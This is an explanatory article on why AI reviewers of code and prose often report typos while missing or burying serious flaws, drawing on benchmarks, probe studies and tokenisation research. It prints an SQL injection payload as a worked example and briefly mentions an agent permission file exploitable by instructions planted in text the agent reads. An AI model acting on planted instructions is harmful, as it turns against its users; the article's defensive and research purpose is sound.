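# Attention to trivial errors over serious problems in AI assistants

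## What the failure is and the steps at which it arises

People use AI assistants to check code, edit prose, grade essays, review scientific papers and screen online posts. In each of these jobs, the assistant has to find problems and report them. Sometimes it corrects a spelling mistake but passes over a security hole, a false conclusion or a threat in the same text.

The assistants run on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a text one small piece at a time. A user gives the model a prompt, which contains the instructions and usually the work to check. The model generates the review, including the order of its remarks, as it does any other text. No built-in checklist forces the review to cover everything in the input.

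Code is a good place to see the failure because programmers can often prove whether code is faulty. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request, which asks to merge code from one branch (a separate working copy of the project) into another, as GitHub's *About pull requests* explains. In code review, colleagues read the changed lines and comment on them before the merge. GitHub's own AI reviewer, Copilot code review, now accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

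### One pull request, four reviews

Suppose a pull request adds this function to an online shop:

```
# Retreive the customer's past orders for one product
def find_orders(customer, product):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + customer
             + "' AND product = '" + product + "'")
    # An emtpy list means that nothing matched
    return database.run(query)
```

The two lines that begin with # are comments, notes for human readers that the computer skips, and each contains a misspelling. The serious problem is the query, which pastes the user's text directly into a database command. MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, shows how a hostile user can exploit a very similar query. A customer who searches for `lamp' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everybody's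 orders. On some database servers, a slightly longer search text deletes all the orders. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the command, and it ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). Switching to a parameterized query is a small repair. It sends the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database treats the text purely as data.

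An AI reviewer might respond to this pull request in any of four ways:

- It explains the injection and proposes a parameterized query, then corrects both misspellings in a second comment.
- It corrects the misspellings, suggests a clearer name for the function, and mentions the query last.
- It corrects the misspellings and stops there.
- It posts no comments.

An issue is anything in an input that a competent reviewer could reasonably point out. A surface error, such as the misspellings, is an issue of spelling, grammar, formatting or style that leaves meaning, function and safety unchanged. A substantive flaw is an issue that makes the work wrong, unsafe or harmful, such as the query, an invalid inference in an essay or a dangerous dose in a medical note. The difference is in the consequences, so a misspelling that turns one drug's name into another's is a substantive flaw. Severity is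 how much harm follows if nobody corrects the issue. A nitpick is a correct comment on an issue too small to be worth the reader's time, so whether the two spelling corrections are nitpicks depends on the reader.

Omission means the model does not report a substantive flaw, whatever else it reports, so the spelling-only review and the empty one are both omissions. Burial means the model reports the flaw but places it among or after trivial comments.

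Recall and precision, the two most common measures of a reviewer, can hide a serious omission. Recall is the share of real issues that the reviewer reports, and precision is the share of the reviewer's comments that are correct. The spelling-only review reports two of the three issues and makes no false claim, so it has a recall of 67% and a precision of 100%. A review that mentioned only the injection would have the same precision but a recall of 33%, so the spelling-only review scores higher even though it misses the only serious issue. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated reviewers of scientific papers, avoids this problem by computing recall separately for critical and minor flaws. Under that method, the spelling-only review has a recall of 0% for critical flaws and 100% for minor ones.

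### Why a list of typos proves little about its cause

The spelling-only review does not show that the typos distracted the model from the query. The model may be unable to recognise the injection at all, in which case it would have missed it in a perfectly spelled file too, and reported the typos here because they were all it found. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) describes a review like this for an SQL injection test case, from an early preview of a tool that GitHub has since rebuilt. But the same preview also posted no comments on 878 files of a program with known memory bugs.

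The stronger claim is displacement, meaning that the model fails to report a substantive flaw that it would have reported if the surface errors were absent. To test this, the experimenter corrects the misspellings, leaves the query unchanged, and compares reviews of the two versions. Each version needs many runs because a model can review the same code differently each time. If the model reports the injection in 30 of 100 runs with the typos, a rise to 80 without them would indicate displacement, but a rise to 31 would not. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, describes a known counterpart in human readers. Radiologists call it satisfaction of search, and it means that finding one abnormality makes a reader less likely to find a second.

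### Five steps from flaw to reader

A substantive flaw gets the reader's attention only if the model detects it, rates it as severe, treats it as part of the task, reports it and places it early. These steps are a way to classify failures, not a description of how the model works internally, since a model generates its review piece by piece and may do several of them at once.

| Step | What the reader sees when it fails | Test |
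|---|---|---|
| Detection | No comment on the flaw | Ask about the flaw directly, in a flawed and a repaired version |
| Severity | A mild comment, or none if the review is short | Give the model the list of issues and ask it to rank them |
| Task | No comment, under a narrow instruction | Repeat with a request for every significant problem |
| Reporting | No comment, although working notes or internal signals point to the flaw | Compare those notes or signals with the final review |
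| Placement | The flaw appears after trivial comments | Read the order |

Four of the five failures can leave the same comment out of a review, so a reader cannot tell them apart from the review alone. The tests can distinguish these failures, though some of the tests have weaknesses.

A direct question about the query tells the model where to look, so a correct answer shows that it can recognise an injection when pointed to it, but not that it would notice one unprompted. The model might also answer yes to any question about danger. Asking the same question about the repaired version checks for this. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, ran this comparison on five models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, using real vulnerabilities and their fixes. The models wrote the same verdict for both versions in 72–97% of cases.

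That result doesn't show whether the models failed to detect the flaws or detected them but didn't report them. To find out, Wiryadi trained a probe, a simple classifier whose input is a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Wiryadi tested the probe on 147 vulnerabilities that programmers had fixed by changing a single function. The probe scored the flawed function above the fixed one in 61–67% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The activations therefore contain some information about the flaws that doesn't reach the models' written verdicts. But the signal is weak, and a probe can pick up information that a model doesn't use to produce its answer.

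Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, separated the possibilities more cleanly, using logic problems rather than code. They asked a very small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, yet an internal probe distinguished valid conclusions from altered ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is flawless. The model's own scores for "yes" and "no", taken before it chose between them, did nearly as well at 0.89, but "yes" always scored higher. Moving the cut-off by one constant raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect.

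The same comparison can also show that there is no hidden answer to recover. When Villuri and colleagues had a model track an ant along a long path on a grid, the probe reached only 0.58 and the output scores 0.54. They also describe a third possibility, in which a probe finds the verdict but the output scores do not reflect it. A better prompt or a different threshold can recover a verdict that reaches the output scores, but cannot help a model that never worked the verdict out. A written review has no single yes-or-no threshold to move, so the 81% does not predict results in code review, but it still matters there which case applies.

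Severity judgements are easier to inspect when they are labelled. In May, GitHub began to mark each Copilot comment High, Medium or Low (GitHub, 2026), so a reader would see the misjudgement at once if the injection were marked Low. A page of small comments does not reveal such a mistake. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) summarises earlier research in which roughly 75% of human reviewers' comments concerned maintainability (readability, naming, structure) rather than functional defects. When code is sound, a reviewer has little else to mention, and a comment on structure can matter much more than one on spelling.

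Task scope, the range of matters that an instruction asks the model to report on, affects both whether an omission counts as a failure and how to test for it. If the prompt asks for a spelling check, the spelling-only review does what the user asked, and whether it should also have mentioned the query depends on how much harm the omission would cause. To measure the effect of scope, an experimenter sends the same input again with an open instruction, which asks for every significant problem. Shin counts only the items that a model reports under the open instruction, which excludes problems the model is unable to find. Shin compares the effect to inattentional blindness, people's failure to notice something unexpected while a task occupies them.

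A reviewer can also detect an issue but leave it out of the final text. Earlier versions of Copilot code review waited until the end of a review to write up their results, and GitHub found that this often led to "forgetting" early discoveries. The current version records issues as it reads. Other omissions are deliberate, because developers set a threshold for what to report. A reviewer that mentions every suspicion gains recall but loses precision, and readers tire of false alarms. GitHub has chosen to have Copilot comment sparingly, and it posts nothing in 29% of its reviews. Many of those pull requests may contain nothing worth a comment, and human reviewers often leave none either. Studies that *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* cites found no comments on 64.7% of pull requests. It is hard to judge an empty review without knowing what the code contains, so experimenters often use planted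 errors, which they insert themselves to know what a reviewer should find.

Training also affects the reporting step. After a model has learned from text, developers commonly train it further on human ratings. People score or compare answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Villuri and colleagues point out that this rewards the answer people see and does not directly supervise the computation behind it. GitHub uses readers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to judge whether Copilot's comments help. Readers can vote down an annoying comment but cannot vote on one that never appeared, so GitHub can learn little about omissions from reactions alone. It also tests the tool against known code issues, which can reveal omissions.

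Judging where a response places the serious issue requires agreement about which issue is serious, but not access to the model. Phan and colleagues treat burying that issue as a significant failure in its own right, reasoning that authors prioritize the issues they read first. In a pull request, comments are attached to particular lines, so their order partly follows the file, and severity labels have to show some of the priority that position would show in a written report.

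### The law of triviality

Human committees behaved like this long before there were AI reviewers. Parkinson (1957), in the satirical book *Parkinson's Law*, imagined a finance committee that approves a $10,000,000 atomic reactor in two and a half minutes, then argues for forty-five minutes about a $2,350 bicycle shed and for an hour and a quarter about coffee that costs $4.75 a month. Parkinson's law of triviality, which Cook (2009) quotes in *Parkinson's law*, holds that the time spent on an item is "in inverse proportion to the sum involved". Kamp (1999), in *Why Should I Care What Color the Bikeshed Is?*, applied the story to software in a message to fellow developers of the FreeBSD operating system, who had argued for many days over whether the "sleep" command should accept fractions of a second. In Kamp's retelling, people assume that somebody else has checked the reactor because it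 is too vast to grasp, but anyone can build a shed, so somebody will always use the discussion to show that he is paying attention. Programmers still call such arguments bikeshedding.

Both accounts explain the failure by who feels competent to speak. Of Parkinson's eleven committee members, four do not know what a reactor is and three more do not know what it is for. Mr. Brickworth, almost the only one who understands the subject, has several doubts about the estimate but says nothing, because he would have to start by explaining reactors to people who will not admit their ignorance. He fails to report problems that his colleagues fail to detect. A language model has no standing in a committee to protect, and many models that correct spelling can also explain SQL injection at length when asked. A model's spelling-only review may resemble bikeshedding but have quite different causes.

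## What AI code reviewers report and what they miss

In early 2025, Amro and Alalfi tested GitHub's Copilot code review, then in public preview, on seven sets of code with known vulnerabilities. Some were whole applications, such as WebGoat, which is deliberately insecure so that programmers can practise on it. Others were short test cases for a single weakness. Amro and Alalfi put each set into a pull request, let Copilot review it with the default settings, and compared its comments with the list of known vulnerabilities.

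| Code | Files reviewed | Comments on first review | Subject of the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allsafe, a mobile app | 117 of 123 | 4 | Two possible crashes, two other points unrelated to security |
| WebGoat, a web application | 1,011 of 1,019 | 1 | A typo |
| Test case for cross-site scripting | 6 of 9 | 0 | |
| Test case for SQL injection | 4 of 9 | 2 | Spelling |
| Wireshark, a network analysis program | 878 of 898 | 0 | |
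| Test case for an insecure cookie | 7 of 11 | 2 | Spelling |
| dvws-node, a web service | 46 of 50 | 0 | |

Copilot covered 2,069 files in these first reviews and posted nine comments. Five were about spelling. The other four were all on Allsafe, and at least one was more than a nitpick. In that comment, Copilot warned that a function returned a list of security certificates before the network reply that fills the list had arrived. Repeat reviews added a few more comments, but the total stayed below 20, and none of the comments identified any of the known vulnerabilities.

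Amro and Alalfi published the study in conference proceedings in May 2026, but it describes a preview from more than a year earlier. It shows how an early AI reviewer failed and provides little evidence about Copilot today.

### Did the typos get in the way?

Most of Copilot's comments were about small things, but the Wireshark and WebGoat results suggest that typos didn't use up its attention. A reviewer fixated on spelling would have posted far more corrections. Wireshark's 878 source files almost certainly contain some misspelled comments, and Copilot didn't mention those either. In WebGoat, it reported only one typo in more than a thousand files.

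The repeat reviews also count against distraction as the explanation. When Amro and Alalfi asked for a second review of dvws-node, the number of comments rose from zero to seven, and some concerned password fields and the cleaning of user input. A second request on WebGoat produced a comment about code that writes to fixed positions in an image file and could fail if the image changed. The typos were still there during the second reviews. More likely, the preview had a high threshold for posting anything, and what passed it varied from one run to the next. Chance doesn't explain all of the variation, though, because only the repeat requests included an explicit instruction to review the code.

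Some flaws went unreported because the reviewer never examined the file that contained them. Copilot skipped Allsafe's manifest, the file that sets an Android app's permissions, because the review feature did not support that file type. When Amro and Alalfi asked Copilot's chat assistant to review the same file, it found vulnerabilities.

The study gives no positive evidence that the typos caused the omissions, but it doesn't rule this out completely, because Amro and Alalfi did not repeat the reviews with the spelling corrected.

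### Bugs that human reviewers let through

WebGoat's flaws are deliberate, whereas *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests reviewers on accidental bugs. These come from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with the repair that fixed the bug. The researchers used `git blame`, a command that shows which change last touched each line of a file, to find the pull request that had last changed the lines altered by the repair. They dropped a bug if its lines led to more than one pull request, or if a language model judged that a more careful review would not have prevented it. This left 174 of the 500 bug reports in a human-checked subset of SWE-bench.

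One of the bugs is in a function in Django, a framework for building websites. The function turns web addresses in a text into links and strips any punctuation from the end. It calculated the cutting point from a version of the address in which codes such as `&lt` had become single characters, but then cut the original, longer version at that point, which left stray letters outside the link. A reviewer has to keep track of both versions of the text to catch this.

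The AI reviewer receives the original pull request with nothing to indicate that a bug was later reported. Three language models then judge whether any of its comments identifies the known bug. The best systems were GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, which found 33.7% and 33.0% of the bugs when each wrote a review, then criticised and revised it. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, or about 14 of the 174, although the judges classed 78.0% of its comments as useful.

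Gemini may be commenting on small matters and missing the big ones, but these results can't confirm it, because Pereira and colleagues know of only one bug per pull request. If Gemini pointed out a different, equally serious bug, the judges would have counted the comment as useful and the known bug as missed, just as they would have for a correct remark about style. The judges also had instructions to reject a comment only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. They applied this low bar unevenly, with one judge finding 58.1% of Gemini's comments useful and another 98.1%. Somebody would have to sort the comments by severity to settle the matter.

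After revising its review, GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the high-severity bugs and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones, and GPT-5-mini found 48.8% and 26.0%. Two smaller open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B, showed no clear difference between the two severities. Only 13 bugs had low severity, too few to say much about. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the benchmark, also found that all its agents did best on high-severity bugs. This is hardly independent confirmation, because it used the same two GPT models and a test set built in the same way.

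These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the Copilot study. Pereira and colleagues told the GPT, Gemma and GPT-OSS reviewers to look for bugs and ignore style and formatting, so their results show which bugs a model finds when it isn't reporting typos, but not whether it would otherwise have reported typos instead of bugs. Also, none of the 174 bugs is mainly a security bug, the only kind that Amro and Alalfi looked for.

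How much noise a thorough reviewer makes apparently depends a lot on who judges it. In the first version of the benchmark, asking GPT-5-mini to revise its review raised the share of bugs it found from 18.4% to 27.6% but lowered the number of useful comments per useless one from 2.89 to 0.91. In the second version, which used three judges instead of one, revision improved both detection and usefulness for every model, so only the first result supports keeping reviews short.

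### Why a reviewer can be better at severe defects and still report mostly small ones

*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its known defects from human reviewers' comments. Its benchmark, MCR-Bench, contains 2,269 tasks from pull requests that went through several rounds of comments and revisions. A language model extracted the defects that reviewers had raised, and developers checked the results. MCR-Bench includes trivial defects, so it allows a direct comparison of severe and cosmetic issues.

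The table averages results across seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The hit rate is recall, computed separately for each level. The last column is the hit rate multiplied by how common that level is.

| Severity | Meaning | Share of known defects | Mean hit rate | Found per 1,000 known defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Cosmetic, such as a misspelling | 22.3% | 0.41 | 90 |
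| Minor | Small loss of function, or an easy workaround | 24.5% | 0.40 | 99 |
| Normal | Partial loss of function in some conditions | 29.7% | 0.45 | 134 |
| Major | Major loss of function | 20.2% | 0.52 | 104 |
| Blocker | Stops development, testing or the merge | 2.3% | 0.42 | 10 |
| Critical | Crash, data loss or severe memory leak | 0.9% | 0.52 | 5 |

The models were more likely to identify a critical defect than a trivial one. But trivial defects are about 24 times as common, so the models found 18 trivial defects for every critical one. A programmer who reads the reviews would see many typo corrections and hardly any warnings about crashes, and might well conclude that the models favour typos, because the comments don't show how many defects of each kind the models missed. Major defects are common enough to appear in the reviews too, but trivial and minor defects together make up 43%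 of what the models found.

This partly reconciles the two bodies of evidence. Even a reviewer that is somewhat better at finding severe defects would probably post mostly small comments. But this doesn't explain why the Copilot preview missed every known vulnerability in code full of them. More likely explanations are a weak model, a high posting threshold and unsupported files. The 2026 detection rates are also still low. A model that finds 52% of critical defects misses almost half of them, and any review in which it misses one but corrects a misspelling looks just like the Copilot failure.

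The models fail to report 59% of cosmetic defects. They probably recognise some of these but leave them out of the review, since most of the models can correct a misspelling when asked. Zheng and colleagues inspected a sample of cases and give another reason: severe defects leave clearer traces in the code and in the discussion, while small ones often depend on a project's own conventions.

Blockers do not fit the pattern. Their mean hit rate was 0.42, barely above that for trivial defects, and three of the seven models, including GPT-5.2, found blockers less often than trivial defects. One possible reason is that the label describes a defect's effect on other people's work, and code that stops a project's testing may look harmless in the changed lines. The models also did poorly on security and privacy defects, finding 42% of them, compared with 43% of defects in the wording of comments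 and names. Both results rest on small numbers. The benchmark's averages imply roughly 125 blockers, 50 critical defects and 34 security defects in the whole collection, so the gap between blockers and critical defects may not be reliable.

To find out why the models missed defects, Zheng and colleagues had four programmers go through the failures and sort them by apparent cause:

- In 25.1% of misses, the model stopped mentioning a defect from an earlier round that nobody had fixed.
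- In 23.4%, it did not follow the effects of a change into other files.
- In 22.3%, the defect was visible only to a reader who understood what the code was supposed to do.
- In 15.2%, it accepted a partial fix as complete.
- In 6.5%, it took the developer's word that the code was fine.

The remaining 7.5% had other causes. Distraction by small errors isn't among the named causes, but this is only weak evidence that small errors don't crowd out serious ones. The programmers could tell from the earlier rounds when a defect had been forgotten, but they had no similar way to tell when one had been crowded out.

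MCR-Bench also leaves out the defects that matter most for safety, which are those no human reviewer raised. To keep the answers reliable, Zheng and colleagues removed pull requests that later turned out to have introduced bugs. The benchmark therefore tests whether models find what people found, and the models could read the earlier discussion, where someone may already have described the defect. CR-Bench has the opposite gap because it includes only bugs that human reviewers missed.

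### Newer agents and where they lose the bug

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) combines two sources of known bugs in its benchmark, CRBugBench. Half of the 1,000 public tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer caught before the merge, and half contain a bug that people found and fixed afterwards. The paper tests agents, which are language models that can search the project's files and run commands. Each agent had to rank its findings by severity, and the main score is how often the known bug appears among the first five.

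Claude Opus 5 did this for 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, the earliest of the large models they compared, did it for 47.7%, and the two scores are only five months apart. Opus 5 did better on bugs that human reviewers had caught (79.6%) than on those they had missed (64.2%), so bugs that are hard for people tend to be hard for models too. GPT-5-mini found about a third of the missed bugs both in this benchmark and in CR-Bench-v2. This rough comparison suggests that the higher scores here come mainly from newer models rather than easier bugs.

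Severe bugs were again easier to find. With a bug's other properties held constant, Yang and colleagues estimated that the odds of detection were 1.9 times as high for critical and high-severity bugs as for the rest. If an agent had an even chance of finding a milder bug, it would find a comparable severe one about 66% of the time. Human reviewers did comparatively worse than the agents on severe bugs and better on maintainability problems. This is the reverse of the usual complaint about AI reviewers, but it applies only to bugs, because Yang and colleagues filtered out comments about style, naming and other small matters when they built the benchmark.

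Agents that found the known bug listed it among their first three findings 89% of the time, but most of the models wrote only two to four findings per review, so nearly every finding was in the first three. Opus 5 wrote about six, which makes it a fairer test of whether agents bury the known bug under other findings. Among the bugs that human reviewers had caught, it ranked the known bug first in 48.3% of reviews and in the first ten in 86.0%. So when it found the bug, it ranked it first about 56% of the time, compared with about 17% for a random order. The agents were instructed to rank findings by severity, and a reviewer without that instruction might do worse.

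Yang and colleagues traced the agents' steps to see where they missed the bug. The agent opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, wrote a finding about that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug in only 56.2%. In about a quarter of runs, the agent commented on the right file but named the wrong problem. The agents mostly had trouble understanding the code rather than finding it. On one task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both said it worked as intended. On a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as the correct example and checked the rest of the file against it.

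The agents may also have found some bugs but left them out, because the standard prompt encouraged them to mention only important findings. When Yang and colleagues asked for a comprehensive review, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 2.7 to 4.4 findings per review on the bugs that reviewers had caught, and the share of those bugs in its first five findings rose from 70.0% to 75.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol improved by a similar amount, while Opus 5 hardly changed. The new prompt may also have made the agents search harder, so the gain is an upper limit on how many bugs they had found but not reported under the standard prompt.

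Two other results are relevant to the Copilot preview. Agents found fewer bugs in larger changes, and Amro and Alalfi submitted entire applications as single pull requests, while the median change in CRBugBench was 189 lines. Agents also scored up to 25.5 percentage points lower on 800 further tasks from two private company code collections. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those tasks were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the public tasks. A benchmark of well-known open-source projects therefore probably overstates how well the tools work for many of their users.

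### Instruction files, where the old pattern survives

The evidence that AI reviewers still tend to focus on superficial problems comes from files that contain prose. Many software projects now include instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, which tell coding agents which commands to run and which files to leave alone. A mistake in one can do serious damage. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* describes a permission file that let an agent use a command-line tool with an option that an attacker could exploit by planting instructions in text the agent reads. No compiler or test can check whether an English sentence is correct, so review is the only safeguard.

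The researchers examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files and sorted the reviewers' concerns by type, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Surface structure accounted for 19.0% of the AI reviewers' concerns and 2.8% of the human reviewers' concerns, while completeness and factual correctness accounted for 5.4% of the AI concerns and 24.6% of the human ones. AI reviewers almost never objected that an instruction was unnecessary, out of date or made up. In 39.5% of cases, their reviews were superficial walkthroughs that didn't judge the change.

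The researchers then gave three current agents (Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code) the full project and asked them to review the same changes. The agents raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,962 concerns on a list that human coders had checked.

This result is far worse than any on the code benchmarks, partly because of how the test is scored. Valid problems that only the AI noticed earn no credit, and a match requires the AI to raise the same concern in the same direction. The agents' built-in review commands also come from tools for writing code, and may comment little on changes to text files. Still, neither point explains why AI reviewers' comments in real projects dealt with surface structure nearly seven times as often as people's did. Wrong code often contradicts something else in the project, but a stale or needless instruction may contradict nothing the model can see, so a reviewer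 has to know the project to object to it.

### What developers see and what they act on

Field studies of ordinary code do not show that AI reviewers comment mostly on typos. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) sorted comments from CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, into 13 categories, including one for visual matters such as blank lines and indentation. The most common category was functional defects, where something is missing from the program or works incorrectly. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that 14.0% of AI comments on code that other AI agents had written were about bug fixes, 11.8% about testing, 11.6% about documentation and 5.5% about restructuring code.

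Developers rejected 56.5% of CodeRabbit's comments on functional defects and flagged 35.8% as invalid. Although functional defects are the more serious category, developers rejected these comments about as often as those on documentation, code organisation and the choice of solution, which had rejection rates of 54.2% to 59.4%. Developers also reject comments for reasons other than their being wrong or trivial, for instance because the fix belongs in a different pull request.

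Categories are a poor measure of severity. A functional defect can be a crash or a slightly wrong error message, and a documentation comment can concern a misspelling or an instruction that would lead users to delete their data. These counts also don't measure how often a review contained small comments and missed a serious flaw, because nobody had a list of the flaws in the code.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, lists nitpicks among the problems with AI review, along with comments that are too numerous, inaccurate or slow to check. There is also some evidence that AI comments change what human reviewers look at. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews shifted the attention of expert developers reviewing code. The experts found more low-severity issues than they otherwise would have,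 but no more high-severity ones, and they saved no time.

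## Why surface errors are easier to detect than substantive flaws

A reviewer of the online shop's code can tell that "Retreive" is wrong from that word alone. The dangerous query a few lines below is harder to recognise, for reasons that also apply to essays and medical notes. A surface error is usually visible within a few words, but finding a substantive flaw often requires the reader to combine facts that are far apart. A misspelling also breaks a strong statistical pattern in the language, whereas a wrong dose or a bad inference can read smoothly. Many substantive flaws are omissions, such as a missing security check or a drug trial without a control group, so there is no faulty text to notice.

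### From the search box to the database

Suppose a customer called Ann opens the shop's search page, whose code is in a different file from `find_orders`. The table shows how her text reaches the database.

| Step | What happens | What the reviewer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann types `lamp' OR 'a'='a` into the search box | Customers can type anything here, including quotation marks |
| 2 | The search page's code stores her text as `product` | `product` holds a stranger's text, not a name from the shop's own list |
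| 3 | The same code calls `find_orders` | Nothing on the way removes or neutralises the quotation marks |
| 4 | `find_orders` pastes `product` between two quotation marks | A quotation mark inside the text ends the quotation early |
| 5 | `database.run` sends the result to the database | This function adds no protection of its own |
| 6 | The database returns everybody's orders | The added condition is true for every order |

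The database receives this command:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'ann' AND product = 'lamp' OR 'a'='a'
```

Databases apply AND before OR, so an order qualifies if it is Ann's order for a lamp, or if 'a' equals 'a'.

To prove that the flaw is real, a reviewer has to connect everything in the right-hand column. The pull request shows only step 4 and the call in step 5. The reviewer has to get the rest from other files or from their own knowledge of databases. Zheng and colleagues attributed nearly a quarter of the misses they studied to effects in other files.

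Proving that code has an injection flaw requires establishing several facts, but a reviewer can suspect one after reading two lines, because pasting a variable into a database command is a well-known warning sign. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) explains that injection has the same definition in every application. A programmer can therefore write one rule for a whole language, listing the functions that read user input and the operations that must not receive it unchecked, and a program can search for paths between them.

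### What makes a typo stand out

A language model can give each word a probability based on the words before it. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the word's predicted probability *p*, in units called bits:

surprisal = −log₂(*p*)

Each halving of the probability adds one bit. Here are some hypothetical values for a medical note:

| Word in the note | Predicted probability | Surprisal |
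|---|---|---|
| A correctly spelled word | 0.1 | 3.3 bits |
| The same word, misspelled | 0.0001 | 13.3 bits |
| A wrong dose | 0.05 | 4.3 bits |

In an example clinical note with a misspelled word and a wrong dose, the misspelling is a thousand times less likely than the correct spelling, which makes it about ten bits more surprising. The wrong dose is only one bit more surprising than the correctly spelled word, because many ordinary notes have that number in that position. A reader has to know something about the drug or the patient to recognize that the dose is wrong.

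These values depend on the context and the model. If the note gives the patient's weight and the model uses it well, the wrong dose may become very surprising. A common misspelling such as "recieve" may be less surprising than a rare surname. A text can also have low surprisal without being good. Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková (2026), in *Glitter*, point out that some texts are highly predictable for language models but incomprehensible to people.

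Some of the errors that newspapers correct read smoothly. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) studied corrections to newspaper articles, which contain few grammatical errors. The mistakes included wrong units and wrongly converted kanji, where a Japanese writer's typing software inserts the wrong characters for a sound. The study then created realistic test cases and asked models to mark the incorrect words. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 score of 52%, where 100% would mean perfect precision and recall. The study did not run the same test on ordinary misspellings, so it shows that these errors are hard to find but not how much harder they are than typos.

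High surprisal makes a typo easy for a model to register. It does not show that the model will mention it.

### What happens to a misspelling inside the model

Models process text in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. "Young" may be one token, while the misspelling "youneg" becomes two, "you" and "neg". A model's early layers, the first stages of its computation, put such fragments back together. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes how this works in twelve models. First, attention, which lets a model draw on other parts of the text, carries a signal from the earlier fragments to the last one. The next component combines that signal with the last fragment. The experiments used ordinary words split artificially, so models may process misspellings somewhat differently.

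Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, tested how models handle misspellings. They gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word, so that "a young swan" should produce "cygnet". They kept only definitions that a model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word. Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters still gave the right answer 86%, 93% and 95% of the time, respectively.

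The researchers then looked for "typo neurons", which are more active when the text contains a typo. Splitting a word into more tokens could itself change a neuron's activity, so they also compared the misspelled text with correct text split into the same number of tokens. They switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to typos. In the smallest Gemma model, accuracy on misspelled definitions fell from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. But accuracy on correctly spelled definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so the neurons seem to help with reading words in general, not just typos. The method also can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts.

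Tsuji and colleagues found typo neurons in the middle layers of every model they tested, where earlier research suggests that models use the wider context. They also found attention heads that spread their attention broadly when the text contained typos, instead of focusing on particular tokens. A model may therefore need the whole sentence to work out what "youneg" was meant to be, even though the letters alone show that something is wrong.

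A model can also treat text as misspelled and respond without mentioning it. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters on correctly spelled words split into unusual tokens. The models could repeat the intended word more than 90% of the time, but they could only guess whether they were looking at unusual tokens or a real misspelling. The instruction-tuned version still answered questions in this form fluently, although it apparently took them to be full of spelling mistakes.

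When a model's task is to understand a text and answer, as in Tsuji and colleagues' test, it helps to work around a typo but not to point it out. None of the experiments asked a model for a review, but they make it less puzzling that the code reviewers in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark left most cosmetic defects unmentioned.

### Flaws that leave no text behind

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice missing text. The researchers deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests, gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing. A simple program can do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2%, and no model exceeded 40% on the pull requests.

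Inserted lines were much easier to find than removed ones. Three of the models scored about 99% when the researchers added lines to poems, compared with 30% to 74% when they removed lines. But the added lines came from Harry Potter, so part of the difference may come from how out of place they were in a poem.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism is partly responsible, because it can attend to text that is present but not to a deleted line. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever a line had been deleted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and its score on pull requests from 35.7% to 64.9%. This fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the marker also shows the model where to look, which would help under almost any theory.

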